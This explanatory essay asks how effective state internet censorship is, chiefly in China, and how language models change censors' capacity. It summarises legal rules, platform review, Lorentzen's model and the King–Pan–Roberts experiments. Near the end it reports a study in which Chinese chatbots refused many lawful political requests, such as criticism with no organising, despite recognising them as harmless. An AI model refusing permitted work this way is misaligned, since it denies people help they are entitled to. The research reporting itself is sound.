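# How well state internet censorship works, and what language models change

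## What state censorship does and how its success is measured

Internet censorship is the use of power, usually by a government, to stop people from publishing, finding or reading material online. Most states censor some material, even if only child abuse images or pirated films. Political censorship is harder because the targeted material consists of ordinary words about ordinary places, and the targets can change from week to week.

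China runs the largest censorship system, and most of the evidence comes from there. Its best-known part, the Great Firewall, filters traffic entering and leaving the country. *The Architecture of Digital Repression* (Poetranto, 2026) dates its launch by the Ministry of Public Security to 1998, four years after China's first full connection to the global internet. Much of the daily work happens inside Chinese social media companies. These companies have long had more posts than their staff could read, and their software could match words but not interpret sentences. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, ease that shortage because they can judge posts against written instructions as well as write. How much this matters depends on how often censorship was failing because companies couldn't read and interpret enough posts. Censors also fail because they act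 too late, because encryption hides the text from them, because the companies and officials doing the work have their own interests, and because some people want the information badly enough to go and get it.

### The path of one post

Suppose that Lin, who lives in a Chinese county town, writes a comment under a local news story on a microblogging app: "Lots of us are taking a walk to the county office at six, because of the chemical plant." She attaches a photo of the people already there. Lin is announcing a protest, and "taking a walk" is a euphemism that may slip past a filter.

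The company that runs the app already has Lin's real name. China's Cybersecurity Law forbids network operators, including platforms as well as carriers, from serving anyone who has not given their true identity. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026 (Library of Congress, *China*, 2026). Lin may still show her readers an alias, because the internet regulator's rules for comment sections require only that the company hold her real name (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Administrative Provisions on Comment Threading Services on the Internet*, 2022).

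When Lin presses send, her comment goes through automated review, in which software can hold or block a post before publication without a person reading it first. Platforms have some freedom in how they check most posts, but the regulator requires them to review comments on news before release. Zhang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that this rule arrived amid public anger over the zero-Covid policy. The information available to the company includes the full text, the photo and Lin's posting history. Encryption does not hide her comment from the company, because the encrypted connection ends at the company's own server. The company can check her words against a keyword list. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) explains that the government may supply this list or expect the company to write its own. The company can also compare her photo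 with stored digital fingerprints of forbidden images, but a picture she took ten minutes ago will not match any of them.

Some apps begin checking messages on the phone itself. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) describes YY, a Chinese video network whose app searches chats for listed keywords. When the app finds one, it sends the text and the identities of the sender and receiver to a remote server.

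If the comment gets through, a human reviewer may still find it, another user may report it, or an official may order it down. The Cybersecurity Law, in the English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires an operator that discovers prohibited information to stop transmitting it, delete it, keep it from spreading, preserve the records and report to the authorities. Replies and shares can now show the company what sort of walk Lin meant, but only after people have read her comment. Waiting also risks a larger fine than before. According to Mondaq's *Key amendments to China's cybersecurity law*, the maximum for failing in these duties, in particularly serious cases, rose from 500,000 yuan to 10 million (about $1.4 million). A company weighing that fine against annoying one user has good reason to delete when in doubt.

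It can also leave the comment up but make it hard to find. Zhang and Sastry list several ways to do this: showing a post only to its author (a ghost ban), dropping it from search results, dropping its topic from search suggestions, or ranking it so low that the recommendation software rarely shows it. To Lin, each of these looks the same as if nobody had found the comment interesting.

Suppose a friend puts the photo on a foreign website, and people in the county try to open it. Their requests go through a network operator rather than the platform. In China the operator is mostly China Telecom, China Unicom or China Mobile, the state-owned companies that built and maintain most of the physical network. Poetranto writes that newer providers must use the same infrastructure and get a permit only after a ministry has checked that they filter. An operator can see the domain name a customer looks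 up, the numerical address they connect to and, in most encrypted connections, the name of the site, which the browser sends unencrypted at the start. It cannot see which page the customer reads or what the page contains.

So the operator can forge the answer to the lookup or cut the connection, but it has to block the whole site to stop one photo. This is a common source of overblocking, the blocking of harmless sites or posts along with the intended targets. Hall and colleagues describe an extreme case in which China, in 2020, began blocking every connection that used an early technique for encrypting the site's name, including harmless ones. Better software for reading text helps very little here, because the operator does not have the text. A filter at the border also cannot inspect messages that never cross it. Readers can try circumvention, which means reaching blocked sites through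 a tool such as a virtual private network (VPN), a service that relays encrypted traffic through a server elsewhere. The censor then has to recognise the tool. China's censors test suspected relays by trying to connect to them using the tool's own protocol.

The police are the last part of the system. The *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* prohibits incitement to subvert state power and the spreading of false information that disturbs "the economic and social order", which is broad enough to cover many comments about chemical plants. The same law requires operators to assist the police and to keep network logs for at least six months. An officer can therefore obtain Lin's name and the text of a comment that the platform deleted weeks earlier. The company's sanctions range from a warning to closing her account and barring her from opening another, but only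 the state can detain her.

Other governments control different points on this path. Russia requires providers to install surveillance equipment, known as SORM, at their own expense and under the direct control of the FSB, its security service. Since 2021 it has also required them to use a national version of the domain name system, the internet's address book, which lets the regulator make a site unreachable or send its visitors elsewhere. Myanmar's military frequently shuts the internet down, which would stop a comment like Lin's along with everyone else's internet use.

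### Friction, fear and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts classifies censorship by how it affects people, regardless of who carries it out. She set out the scheme in her dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), and briefly defined its terms in her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017).

Fear uses the threat of punishment to make people silence themselves. In China, Roberts says, the authorities direct it mainly at journalists, activists and others with a large following, and seldom at ordinary users, though the laws are vague enough to cover anyone. Friction makes information slower, costlier or harder to reach without forbidding it outright. Roberts compares it to a tax on readers' time or money. Flooding means publishing large amounts of distracting or favourable material so that readers have to sort through it to find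 unwanted material. A visit to Lin from an officer would be an example of fear. Deleting her comment is friction for everyone who would have read it, and posting two hundred cheerful messages about the county's flower festival under the same place name is flooding.

The categories overlap, since deleting a post and notifying its author both removes the post and warns the author. They differ most in how visible they need to be. A threat has to be noticed to work, while friction works best when nobody recognises it. After Google stopped filtering its search results in 2010, the Chinese government slowed the company's services, letting through only about a quarter of requests to Gmail. A user without other information could easily have blamed Google. Obvious censorship is riskier because it signals to people that the government has something to hide and can prompt them to look for it, as Roberts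 explained to Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction*.

### How software reads the sentence

Keyword matching flags a text because it contains a listed word or phrase, whatever the text means. A list with "protest" and "march" on it lets Lin's sentence through, and adding "walk" would also block harmless posts, such as those about walking a dog. A classifier, a program that sorts texts or images into categories such as allowed and forbidden, learns from examples that people have labelled. It may have learned that a government office, a time of day and a chemical plant tend to occur together in forbidden posts, and so flag Lin's sentence without any listed word. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which presents models for content moderation, explains that a conventional classifier is never given the rule itself. It infers the rule from the labels, so changing the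 rule means retraining the classifier, usually with new examples. A language model can take the written rule and the post together. If the rule is to hold any post that invites people to gather over a grievance, however they phrase it, the model can infer that a walk to a government office at a set hour, because of a factory, is probably such an invitation. Officials can change the rule by editing a sentence. Running the model on every post takes time and computing power, so in some areas OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out anything that might be relevant and runs the slower model only on that.

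All of these programs make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is an allowed item wrongly flagged as forbidden, such as the dog owner's post. A false negative is a forbidden item that the system misses. Recall is the share of forbidden items that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are forbidden. High precision is hard to achieve when forbidden posts are rare. If a platform gets ten million posts a day and 10,000 of them break the rules, a filter that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest produces 9,000 correct flags and 99,900 false ones. Its precision is about 8 percent. The company must then pay people to read about 109,000 posts a day or block them all. If better software cuts the rate of wrong flags to 0.1 percent, the number of flagged posts falls to about 19,000 and precision rises to 47 percent.

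### Capture, reach and outcome

Suppose the platform deletes Lin's comment after forty minutes. Whether the censors have succeeded depends on which of three measures is used. Capture is how much forbidden material they remove, and how fast. Reach is how many people still see the material or look for it. Outcome is what happens to people's beliefs, to protest and, in the end, to the regime's hold on power. People arguing about whether censorship "works" often switch between these measures.

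High capture does not guarantee low reach. Attention online is very uneven, so a platform can delete 99 of 100 copies of a photo and miss the one that half the county has opened. It can also delete all 100 too late, six hours after the march began. A clumsy deletion may itself attract readers. Reach can also be low when capture is low, if the remaining posts are hard to find or few people want them. Roberts's book *Censored* argues that a porous system serves the Chinese government better than a perfect barrier would. On that view, a leak does not prove that the system has failed. Her later review, *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), identifies three things that help people withstand censorship: awareness that it is happening, an incentive to seek the information, and the resources to get round the block. Measures of a filter's accuracy do not cover these factors.

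Reach is also a poor guide to outcome. Lin's neighbours can smell the plant, and may fill the square without having read a word online. A hundred thousand strangers may read her comment and stay at home because they live far away or expect the police. Fifty readers can be enough if they live nearby and are willing to protest. If nobody protests, deletion may not be the reason, since the county may have promised to move the plant. If a language model spotted 95 percent of forbidden posts in a test, that result would measure its recall. It would not establish the rate of capture on a working platform, and would reveal even less about the stability of a government.

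### Why the evidence is hard to collect

To study deleted posts, researchers have to copy posts as they appear and check later which are gone. Authors will have deleted some of these themselves. A record of deletions also omits posts that automated review blocked before they appeared. Self-censorship is even harder to measure, because comments that people were too frightened to write leave no record.

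Secret rules make a censor's recall hard to measure, because computing it requires counting all the forbidden posts, including those that stayed up, and so requires knowing what the censor forbids. Outsiders usually infer the rules from what disappears. If a harmless-looking post about the flower festival vanishes, it may be a false positive, or the festival may have become a forbidden subject that morning, and outsiders can't tell which from the deletion alone. Zhang and Sastry point out that hidden demotion is harder to establish than deletion because platforms' ranking algorithms are opaque. Network blocking is the easiest to test from outside, since a researcher can request the same site from inside and outside the country and compare the responses. But after one forbidden request, the Chinese system may keep disrupting harmless connections between the same machines, which can spoil the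 next test.

Research coverage is also uneven. Poetranto finds that researchers have studied filtering and takedown requests far more than what network operators do, and most of the detailed work on posts concerns China, which combines domestic platforms, state-owned carriers and heavy legal liability for companies. Few governments have that combination. Russia's internet developed under private providers with little state oversight until about 2012, and Myanmar's operators passed to military-linked owners only after the 2021 coup. A government with no control over the platform its citizens use cannot have a comment like Lin's reviewed before publication. It has to block the site, pressure a foreign company or pursue the author, so a Chinese figure for capture is a poor guide to how well its censorship would work. Findings on how readers respond to delay and inconvenience may apply better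 to other countries, though this needs testing in each one.

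## Why censors are selective, and what cheap machine reading might change

Even a censor with unlimited staff has to choose what to delete. China's censors leave much angry criticism online, and political scientists give two main reasons a government might want this. Most critical posts do not help people act together, and a ruler who silences every complaint stops hearing what is going wrong. Both reasons affect how a government would use software that could read everything.

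### Crowds and expectations

Protesting is dangerous for ten people and much safer for ten thousand, so most people decide whether to join by guessing how many others will. Under a repressive government they guess badly because people hide what they think, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Neighbours who all hate a chemical plant may each think that hardly anyone agrees. A public sign of anger corrects this mistake, and people who see it know that others have seen it too. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, a study of how chatbots handle political requests, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) conclude from this literature that information threatens an authoritarian ruler by creating shared expectations, and that criticism alone is much less dangerous.

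One photo can change the size of a protest. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 300 of Lin's neighbours want the plant gone. Fifty will walk to the county office whatever happens, another hundred will go if they expect at least 40 people there, and the remaining 150 will go if they expect at least 120. If everyone sees Lin's photo of the first fifty, the hundred join them, and the crowd of 150 then brings out the rest, so all 300 end up in the square. If the platform hides the photo in time, the police face only fifty people, although everyone's opinion of the plant is the same.

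A ruler with limited staff therefore gains most by removing signs that people are gathering or could gather. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, say a post has "collective action potential" if it is linked to a real-world event or person able to bring crowds together, whether the post supports or opposes the government. They contrast this idea with a "state critique" theory, in which censors remove whatever makes the government look bad.

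The state-critique and collective-action theories make different predictions about a furious essay on a corrupt mayor that isn't tied to any event. Censors should delete it if they care about criticism and leave it up if they care about crowds. The predictions also differ for posts that praise the government during a protest or call people out to rally for it. Censors who care about crowds have reason to delete even these posts, because a patriotic rally gives people practice in assembling without permission, shows the organisers who will turn up, and may turn to a different cause. China's leaders have had many crowds to worry about; a sociologist at Tsinghua University counted 180,000 "mass incidents" in 2010. King and colleagues concluded from posts on nearly 1,400 Chinese sites that the collective-action theory was right and the state-critique theory wrong. Researchers have since checked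 that conclusion with posting experiments and leaked logs.

### What silence costs a ruler

A government also has a reason to allow some critical reporting, because it needs to know what its own officials are doing. A mayor who steals the school-building budget will not report himself, and his superiors in Beijing are far away. In 2000 the newspaper *Southern Weekend* revealed that unsafe blood collection, often with the collusion of local officials, had infected whole villages in Henan with HIV. In 2007 a television journalist exposed forced labour in brick kilns. *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2009) cites both cases and notes that most investigative reports draw objections only from the local governments they embarrass.

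His paper, an early version of Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014), models a central government and many local officials, each responsible for one community. The government first sets a wage, a punishment for any official whose community appears in a bad news report, and a cutoff, the maximum share of communities about which the press may publish bad news. Officials who have a chance to be corrupt then decide whether to take it. Communities turn out well or badly, partly because of their official's honesty and partly because of national conditions that nobody observes directly. Journalists report bad outcomes until they reach the cutoff, and the government punishes the officials whose communities were reported on. Finally, each unhappy community decides whether to revolt, knowing that a revolt is more likely to succeed if more communities join.

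If *d* is the true share of unhappy communities and *k* is the cutoff, the public sees whichever is smaller. If the reported share is below *k*, everyone knows it is the true share. If it equals *k*, people know only that the true share is at least *k*.

This uncertainty can be enough to prevent a revolt. Suppose, with figures that are not Lorentzen's, that the chance of success equals the share of communities that join, and that an unhappy community revolts only if it puts that chance above 75 percent. Suppose also that every level of national discontent is equally likely beforehand. Under a free press, revolt breaks out whenever more than 75 percent of communities are unhappy. If censors stop the reports at 40 percent, an unhappy community that sees them reach that limit knows only that the true share is between 40 and 100 percent. Even after treating its own unhappiness as evidence of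 wider discontent, it estimates the share at about 74 percent and stays at home, even if the true figure is 95 percent. The government has still learned about 40 communities in every 100, and in the model a heavy enough penalty on their officials keeps the other officials honest too. A total blackout would also have prevented revolt, but it would have exposed no corrupt officials.

The scheme works only if reporters cover just local failings, because national coverage would reveal the number that the cutoff hides. Lorentzen finds the same limit in a saying about Chinese journalism, that reporters should swat flies but leave tigers alone. In the 2014 version, the regime also changes how much reporting it allows as social tension rises and falls. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, the Central Propaganda Department let reporters investigate for a time, then made them follow the official line.

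Social media posts carry the same kind of information. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, examined 13.2 billion posts from the microblogging platform Weibo and found millions that discussed protests and even more that explicitly alleged corruption. The corruption allegations helped predict who would later face charges.

Complaints that inform a ruler can also spread protest. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2024) compares daily protests and strikes in cities with strong and weak Weibo ties, before and after the platform existed. The researchers estimate that Weibo's links between cities raised the chance of a protest elsewhere within two days of the first by 34 percent of its average level, and the equivalent chance for strikes by 21 percent. They also estimate that by 2013 the largest weekly wave of protests reached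 cities with nearly 15 percent of China's population, compared with 6 percent had Weibo not existed. Censors had already removed most posts about where and when to meet, and the remaining posts mostly explained what had caused a protest and expressed anger about it. Readers may have taken these posts as a sign that the authorities were tolerating protest that week, or may have become angry themselves. A policy of keeping complaints and deleting logistics therefore fails in part, even if the censor reads every post correctly, because the same post can inform Beijing and encourage protest in another city.

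Software that reads posts before they appear could ease this trade-off. In Lorentzen's model, the government never learns what a blocked report contained. But a platform can hide Lin's comment from her neighbours and still pass it to the provincial capital. Officials would then learn about complaints without crowds forming around them, as long as people keep writing complaints that nobody answers.

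### Friction as a price

People can still find a post that censors have hidden at home, so the effect of hiding it depends on how hard people are willing to look. Suppose, for illustration, that the value people place on a piece of forbidden news follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most care little and a few care a great deal. Suppose also that the burden of reaching the news, counting time, money and nuisance, is 3 on the same scale. Only people who value the news at more than 3 will look for it. Their share is *e* raised to the power of minus the burden divided by the mean, which here is *e*⁻³, or about 5 percent.

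Then a crisis doubles the mean, and 22 percent go looking even though the censor has changed nothing. Raising the cost to 5 brings the share down to 0.7 percent in calm times and 8 percent in the crisis. So the stricter system lets more people through in a crisis than the looser one does on an ordinary day. To hold the crisis share at 5 percent, the government would have to double the original cost to 6. Real tastes will not follow this curve exactly, and costs differ between people. A student who already has a VPN, for example, faces almost no extra cost.

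Small delays do seem to change many people's behavior. Roberts cites Google's finding that slowing search by 400 milliseconds cut the number of searches by 0.44 percent. After China began throttling Google in 2010, its share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter to 3 percent in 2013. Google had also moved its mainland users to its Hong Kong site, and the carrier China Unicom had dropped Google's search service, so the slowness was not the only cause. Some users Roberts interviewed kept using Google because they knew who was slowing it down and wanted to defy them.

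Language models help censors delete more copies of a news story on domestic sites, so readers have to work harder to find it. This does nothing to reduce readers' desire for the news, and a wave of noticeable deletions may increase it.

### The argument that language models favour the censor

In 2023, after OpenAI had released its model GPT-4, an argument appeared in AI safety circles that language models would be a great help to censors. It has five premises:

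1. Censorship has always run short of attentive readers. Tsarist censors let Marx's *Capital* into Russia because they took it for dull economics. Two of them in turn passed Nikolay Chernyshevsky's novel *What Is to Be Done?*, which went on to inspire Lenin. States that could not read everything relied on informers and fear.
2. The internet made the shortage worse. Older software suppresses a scandal well once people have told it what to look for, but a new scandal spreads before they do.
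3. Language models can make judgements that used to need a person, even when the instructions are vague and keep changing.
4. They work in seconds and cheaply (at 2023 prices, GPT-4 could read a day's output of the *New York Times* for about seven dollars), so a platform can check a message before anyone sees it.
5. Governments and companies that already want to censor will therefore use them, on private messages as well as public posts, and will keep people to write the rules and settle doubtful cases.

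The original demonstration was weak. GPT-4, instructed to act as a tsarist censor, approved a harmless passage from Chernyshevsky's novel and flagged a description of a seamstresses' commune. But the book is famous for having got past the censors, and GPT-4 had very probably been trained on commentary about it.

The argument's caveats have held up better. A filter can deter people without being accurate. If it blocks many harmless posts, users complain but learn to avoid the subject, which suits the government. But regimes may also overreach. If the messaging app WeChat stopped people from complaining to a friend about a rude clerk, they might move the conversation somewhere the state cannot read and pick up habits of secrecy they had never needed before.

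### Objections and replies

One objection is that older filters already catch much forbidden material, because a lot of it is repetitive, as spam is, and simple methods detect repetition well. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026) reports that a WeChat user then joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality. The message disappeared from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. A keyword list could have triggered this if someone had added "immortality" to it.

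Simple filters fail when people reword things. Chinese users have long written "river crab" for "harmony", the official slogan, because the two sound alike. King and colleagues wrote in 2013 that such tricks easily got past keyword blocking. The tricks did not work on human censors, who still did much of the content filtering by reading posts by hand. Individual sites employed up to 1,000 censors. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, writes that the big platforms have since adopted machine learning but still send ambiguous cases to people. So a language model's benefit to censors is whatever it adds to existing classifiers and human reviewers. It should help a lot with euphemism and context, but hardly at all with detecting more copies of a known photo.

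Others argue that propaganda matters more than deletion. A government hardly needs to hide a story if it has taught its citizens to dismiss it as foreign disinformation and mock anyone who brings it up. Critics usually reply that people stop believing official stories when they can check them. During Brazil's Car Wash corruption investigation, officials played down the allegations, but journalists traced the money and politicians went to jail. However, flooding the internet with other material can work without convincing anyone if it makes the truth tedious to find.

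In the price example, if propaganda during the crisis brought the average value of the news back from 2 to 1, the share of people looking for it would fall from 22 percent to 5 percent. Raising the price from 3 to 5 would lower the share only to 8 percent. *Resilience to Online Censorship* describes regimes reducing both the demand for uncensored information and people's awareness of censorship. Language models can also write propaganda, so this objection weakens the case for machine reading more than the case that the models help the state.

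A third difficulty is that the standards keep shifting. Officials can reword a language model's instructions to keep up, but only if they know what to write. In November 2022, people protesting against China's Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper. Before the first photos spread, no sensible rule would have forbidden a picture of someone holding a blank page. Lorentzen's model suggests a deeper problem, which is that whether a complaint is acceptable can depend on how many others the government has already allowed. If it allows complaints about 40 towns and no more, the complaint about the fortieth town is acceptable and the one about the forty-first is not, though the two may match word for word. Software cannot tell them apart from the text alone, so it needs a running count and someone to set the limit.

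### Training on what people dare to say

Yang and Roberts (2023) object in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and self-censorship remove dissent from a country's online text. The more a state represses, the less useful that text becomes for training a classifier to censor. The classifier sees few examples of what it has to catch, and those few are often in coded language.

Farrell (2023) recounts in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that Yang tested this on 10 million Weibo posts, scoring them with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. Adding more censored posts to the training data barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese-speaking users of Twitter, which was not censored, improved accuracy significantly. Yang writes in a later summary, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, that accuracy falls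 as repression rises, and falls most in political crises, when governments need it most.

The Twitter result also suggests that text from open societies could improve censorship tools, as Yang (2024) warns in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, though how much is less clear. Law considers imported data only partly useful because political talk on Weibo and WeChat differs so much from talk on foreign platforms. He cites simulations in which imported data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. The two views are compatible if foreign text reduces the effect of that bias without eliminating it. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the state cannot collect their coded language as training material.

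Language models change this problem more than Yang's experiment can show, because he tested a classifier that learned from labelled posts. A general language model has already learned from enormous amounts of uncensored text, including arguments about Chinese politics, and it can apply a rule without labelled examples from Weibo. The data problem should therefore hamper it much less in recognising dissent that someone has actually written.

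Estimating what silent people think is a different task. If residents say nothing about the plant because they are afraid, no model can read their views from their posts, and foreign users are a poor substitute for them. The model may also be biased. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that state-controlled media shape models' outputs through their training data. Silence also limits what censors can learn by reading complaints in private, which looked like a way round Lorentzen's trade-off, because many people will stop writing complaints once they learn that their complaints vanish.

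In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) go further and argue that better AI cannot solve the censor's problem at all. Every system needs a threshold for calling something risky. A low threshold flags and angers innocent people, while a high one misses real threats. They add that dissidents are so rare that false alarms will far outnumber real finds, no matter how much processing power the censor has.

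Greater accuracy does reduce false alarms, as it did for the platform with ten million posts a day. Their argument also concerns suspects, and a wrongly deleted post harms its author far less than a wrongful arrest would, so the 2023 point about inaccurate filters applies better to friction than to policing. Their stronger evidence is about officials. In 2022, authorities in Henan reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to keep them from travelling to a protest. A more accurate model would not have helped, because the false codes were deliberate.

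### Which failures better reading could fix

These arguments suggest a way to sort censorship failures by cause. Each cause should produce different evidence, so researchers can check which one was responsible.

| Cause of failure | Expected trace | Effect of better reading |
|---|---|---|
| Too little reading capacity | A rule exists, but posts survive if they are reworded, arrive in a surge or appear when few reviewers are working | Large |
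| Timing | Posts survive until officials decide on a rule, then disappear together | Shortens the delay after the decision, but not the delay before it |
| Encryption | Wording makes no difference to what gets through, because the censor has no text | None, unless software checks messages on the phone |
| Incentives | Staff or software recognise a post correctly, then delete too much or too little | Little, until someone changes the rewards and penalties |
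| Demand | More people look for the material although the censor removes as much as before | Raises the cost of looking, but leaves the wish intact |

Roberts studied online discussion of 120 self-immolations in protests over Tibet between 2011 and 2013, and found that bursts of discussion lasted longer when the event fell on a weekend, when censorship was lighter. Censorship was probably lighter because fewer reviewers were at work. If so, software that runs all week should remove the difference between weekends and weekdays.

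Refusals that stem from incentives can be mistaken for poor reading. Liu and colleagues gave four Chinese-developed chatbots requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The chatbots refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without any organising. They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of a government, against 24 percent of those that only expressed support. At least three of the chatbots could usually tell criticism from organising, although the refusals suggest otherwise. When the researchers asked the chatbots in Chinese to classify the same requests, the three that never refused the task recognised that such criticism involved no organising 95 percent of the time.

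The models could distinguish content that might spur collective action from other criticism, but they did not limit their refusals to the former. This may be because developers risk more by allowing too much than by refusing too much. It could also come from caution left over from safety training or from the influence of state media in the training data, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. A chatbot refusing a request also differs from a platform deleting a post. Still, if platforms are penalized more for allowing too much than for deleting too much, better machine reading could lead them to delete more useful criticism, and the central government would lose some of the information that selective censorship was supposed to preserve.

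The cleanest test would be a platform that switches to a language model while keeping the same rules and staff. Reworded posts on subjects that are already forbidden should start to disappear much faster. Posts about a new kind of event should last as long as before, until officials issue an instruction. If those posts also disappear faster before any instruction, the model is probably predicting what officials will want, and some failures that looked like bad timing happened because too few censors had good political judgement.

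## Experiments that submit posts to Chinese platforms

The 2013 finding that China's censors spare criticism and delete talk of protests came from tracking which published posts were later deleted, so it missed posts that automated review had blocked before publication. That omission alone could have produced the finding. Suppose people write 100 critical posts and 100 supportive ones, and software blocks 50 of the critical posts before they appear. Human reviewers then delete a tenth of the rest, 5 critical posts and 10 supportive ones. An observer sees a deletion rate of 10 percent for both kinds and concludes that censors don't target criticism, although they have removed 55 critical posts and only 10 supportive ones.

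The same three political scientists, King, Pan and Roberts, tried to rule this out by writing posts themselves. *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014) reports the first large randomised experiment on Chinese censorship. Because the researchers had written every post, they could see what happened to each one. A site could publish it and leave it up, publish it and remove it (usually within a day), hold it for review and later publish it, hold it and delete it, or block the account. Someone who only collects published posts never sees the last two outcomes. Sites usually told the user when a post was under review, and when they didn't, the team could tell because the post had no public web address.

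### Twelve hundred posts on a hundred sites

The team opened two accounts on each of 100 sites. These were 97 leading blog sites, which carried 87 percent of blog posts, and the top three microblogging platforms. The government ran 20 of the sites, state-owned enterprises 25 and private firms 55. Some sites accepted only users in a particular place, so the team submitted many of the posts from inside China.

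The posts had to be about current news or they would have stood out. In three rounds between 18 April and 4 July 2013, the researchers picked events that people were already discussing heavily. Four counted as collective-action events:

- Villagers in Panxu, in Fujian province, smashed police cars and seized the local Party secretary in a dispute over farmland taken for a golf course.
- A 20-year-old mother set herself on fire in protest at China's policies in Tibet, and her funeral drew protesters.
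- A clash between Uyghurs and police in Xinjiang left 24 people dead.
- The artist Ai Weiwei released an album about his imprisonment. No crowd gathered, but the definition includes people who have organised crowds before.

For comparison, the researchers chose eight subjects unconnected to any protest, including fines for running yellow lights, a rental tax, a stock market crash and a corruption inquiry into a vice governor of Sichuan.

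Native speakers then wrote 1,200 unique posts of 100 to 200 characters each, half supporting the government and half criticising it. They modelled these on real posts, including some that censors had removed. The same writers produced every combination of stance and event, so writing style could not explain a difference in treatment. The researchers also matched keywords between the posts they compared, so any difference would have to come from what a post was about, not from a single word on a blocklist.

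In each round an account submitted two posts. One account might praise the government's handling of a protest and attack a tax, while another might do the reverse. The researchers randomised which pair an account got, the order of the two posts and the events. No account argued both sides of the same event.

### What the sites removed

Posts about the four collective-action events were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about the ordinary subjects. Whether a post supported or criticized the government made almost no difference. Supportive posts were censored slightly more often than critical ones in six of the 12 subjects and slightly less often in the other six. Only one of the 12 differences was statistically significant, about what chance would produce.

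With only about 50 supportive and 50 critical posts per protest, a single comparison could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. The even split across 12 subjects is better evidence than any one comparison.

Censors may delete loyal posts about protests because the government fears any crowd, friendly or hostile, or because deleting a whole subject is easier than judging each post. King and colleagues describe censors noticing a burst of posts, identifying the event that caused it, and deleting all the posts if that event could bring people together. Censors following this procedure never have to decide which side a post takes. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and language models would have different effects under each. If the government objects to any crowd, censors with better software would still delete the loyal posts. If they deleted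 loyal posts because sorting them took too much work, a language model could do the sorting, and censors could leave those posts up, so people would see a protest discussed only by those who opposed it.

The sites treated posts about two events just outside the definition much like posts about ordinary subjects. One was a march by tens of thousands of people in Hong Kong on 1 July 2013. The other was an online campaign in which people posed with copies of a women's rights advocate's sign protesting against a school principal who was under investigation for taking six pupils to a hotel. Censors at the time seem to have cared mainly about crowds on mainland streets.

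To study criticism of the top leadership, the researchers went back to collecting published posts. In December 2013 Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at a Beijing chain restaurant, and people used the visit to argue about corruption, house prices and the absence of elections. Of 82,280 posts on the subject, censors removed 18 percent of those critical of Xi, 14 percent of those supporting him and 21 percent of those that merely described the visit. These figures again omit any attack on Xi that software held before publication, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment for the claim that people could say what they liked about their leaders.

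### How keyword review failed

Of the 100 sites, 66 automatically reviewed at least some posts, and together they held 40 percent of all the team's submissions. Of the held posts, 63 percent never appeared, which is a quarter of all submissions. These rates apply to posts about politics and public affairs. Sites probably hold a smaller share of everyday posts, because holding 40 percent of those would drive users away.

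The software held posts about protests only slightly more often than the others, and for three of the four events the difference could have been chance. To estimate how much this contributed to the extra censorship of protest posts, the researchers calculated how the probability of censorship would have changed if the software had held them exactly as often as posts on ordinary subjects. The change was 0.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.7 to 1.6. Nearly all of the 20 to 40 points therefore arose in some other way, which King and colleagues take to be people reading the posts.

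So the software held a great many posts but did little to help reviewers identify the ones about protests, which the censors were looking for.

This result is harder to interpret than the main one, for two reasons. The team could randomise what it submitted but not which posts the software held, so the estimate depends on assumptions that randomisation does not guarantee. The two groups of posts were also matched on keywords, so a program that looks only for listed words would struggle to tell them apart. A keyword filter might do better on real posts, since those about a protest probably contain more protest words than those about a tax.

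The filters performed so badly because they caught common words as well as words about protest. King and colleagues compared held posts with the rest to work out which words had probably triggered review. These included "demonstration" and "go on the streets", but also "government", "law", "masses" and "China". An April 2013 list of review keywords that a software provider gave its clients contained all the words they had found that related to earlier events.

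The words that trigger the filters appear in praise as readily as in complaints. In nine of the 12 subjects, the filters held supportive posts somewhat more often than critical ones, though most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. One of the clearer differences was in posts about the government's new anti-corruption policy. Supporters used the word "corruption" more often than critics did, partly because the Chinese for "anti-corruption" contains the word for "corruption".

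The researchers conclude that people corrected the software's mistakes, which is true of the overall pattern, but the correction was far from complete. Protest posts made up a third of the submissions, and even rejecting every protest post that was held would not account for all the held posts that never appeared. By a rough calculation, at least a fifth of held posts were about other subjects and never appeared. Reviewers may have rejected them, or nobody may have read them.

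Government sites held back the largest share of posts, followed by state-owned enterprises and then private firms. The researchers' explanation is that a government employee who lets a call to protest through can lose the job at once, while a private company wants lively posts that attract users and usually faces only general pressure from officials. A cautious employee has little reason to worry about the harmless posts a poor filter delays. Better software would let that employee hold back fewer of them at the same risk, but the employee would still have little reason to adopt it.

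### The researchers' own forum

To see the censorship tools from the inside, the team set up a discussion forum in China. They bought a web address, rented server space and installed one of the country's most popular forum packages, then posted and censored their own messages. Nobody else could use the site. Running it let them question the software company's support staff, whose job was to answer, and so avoid some of the risks of interviewing censors in secret.

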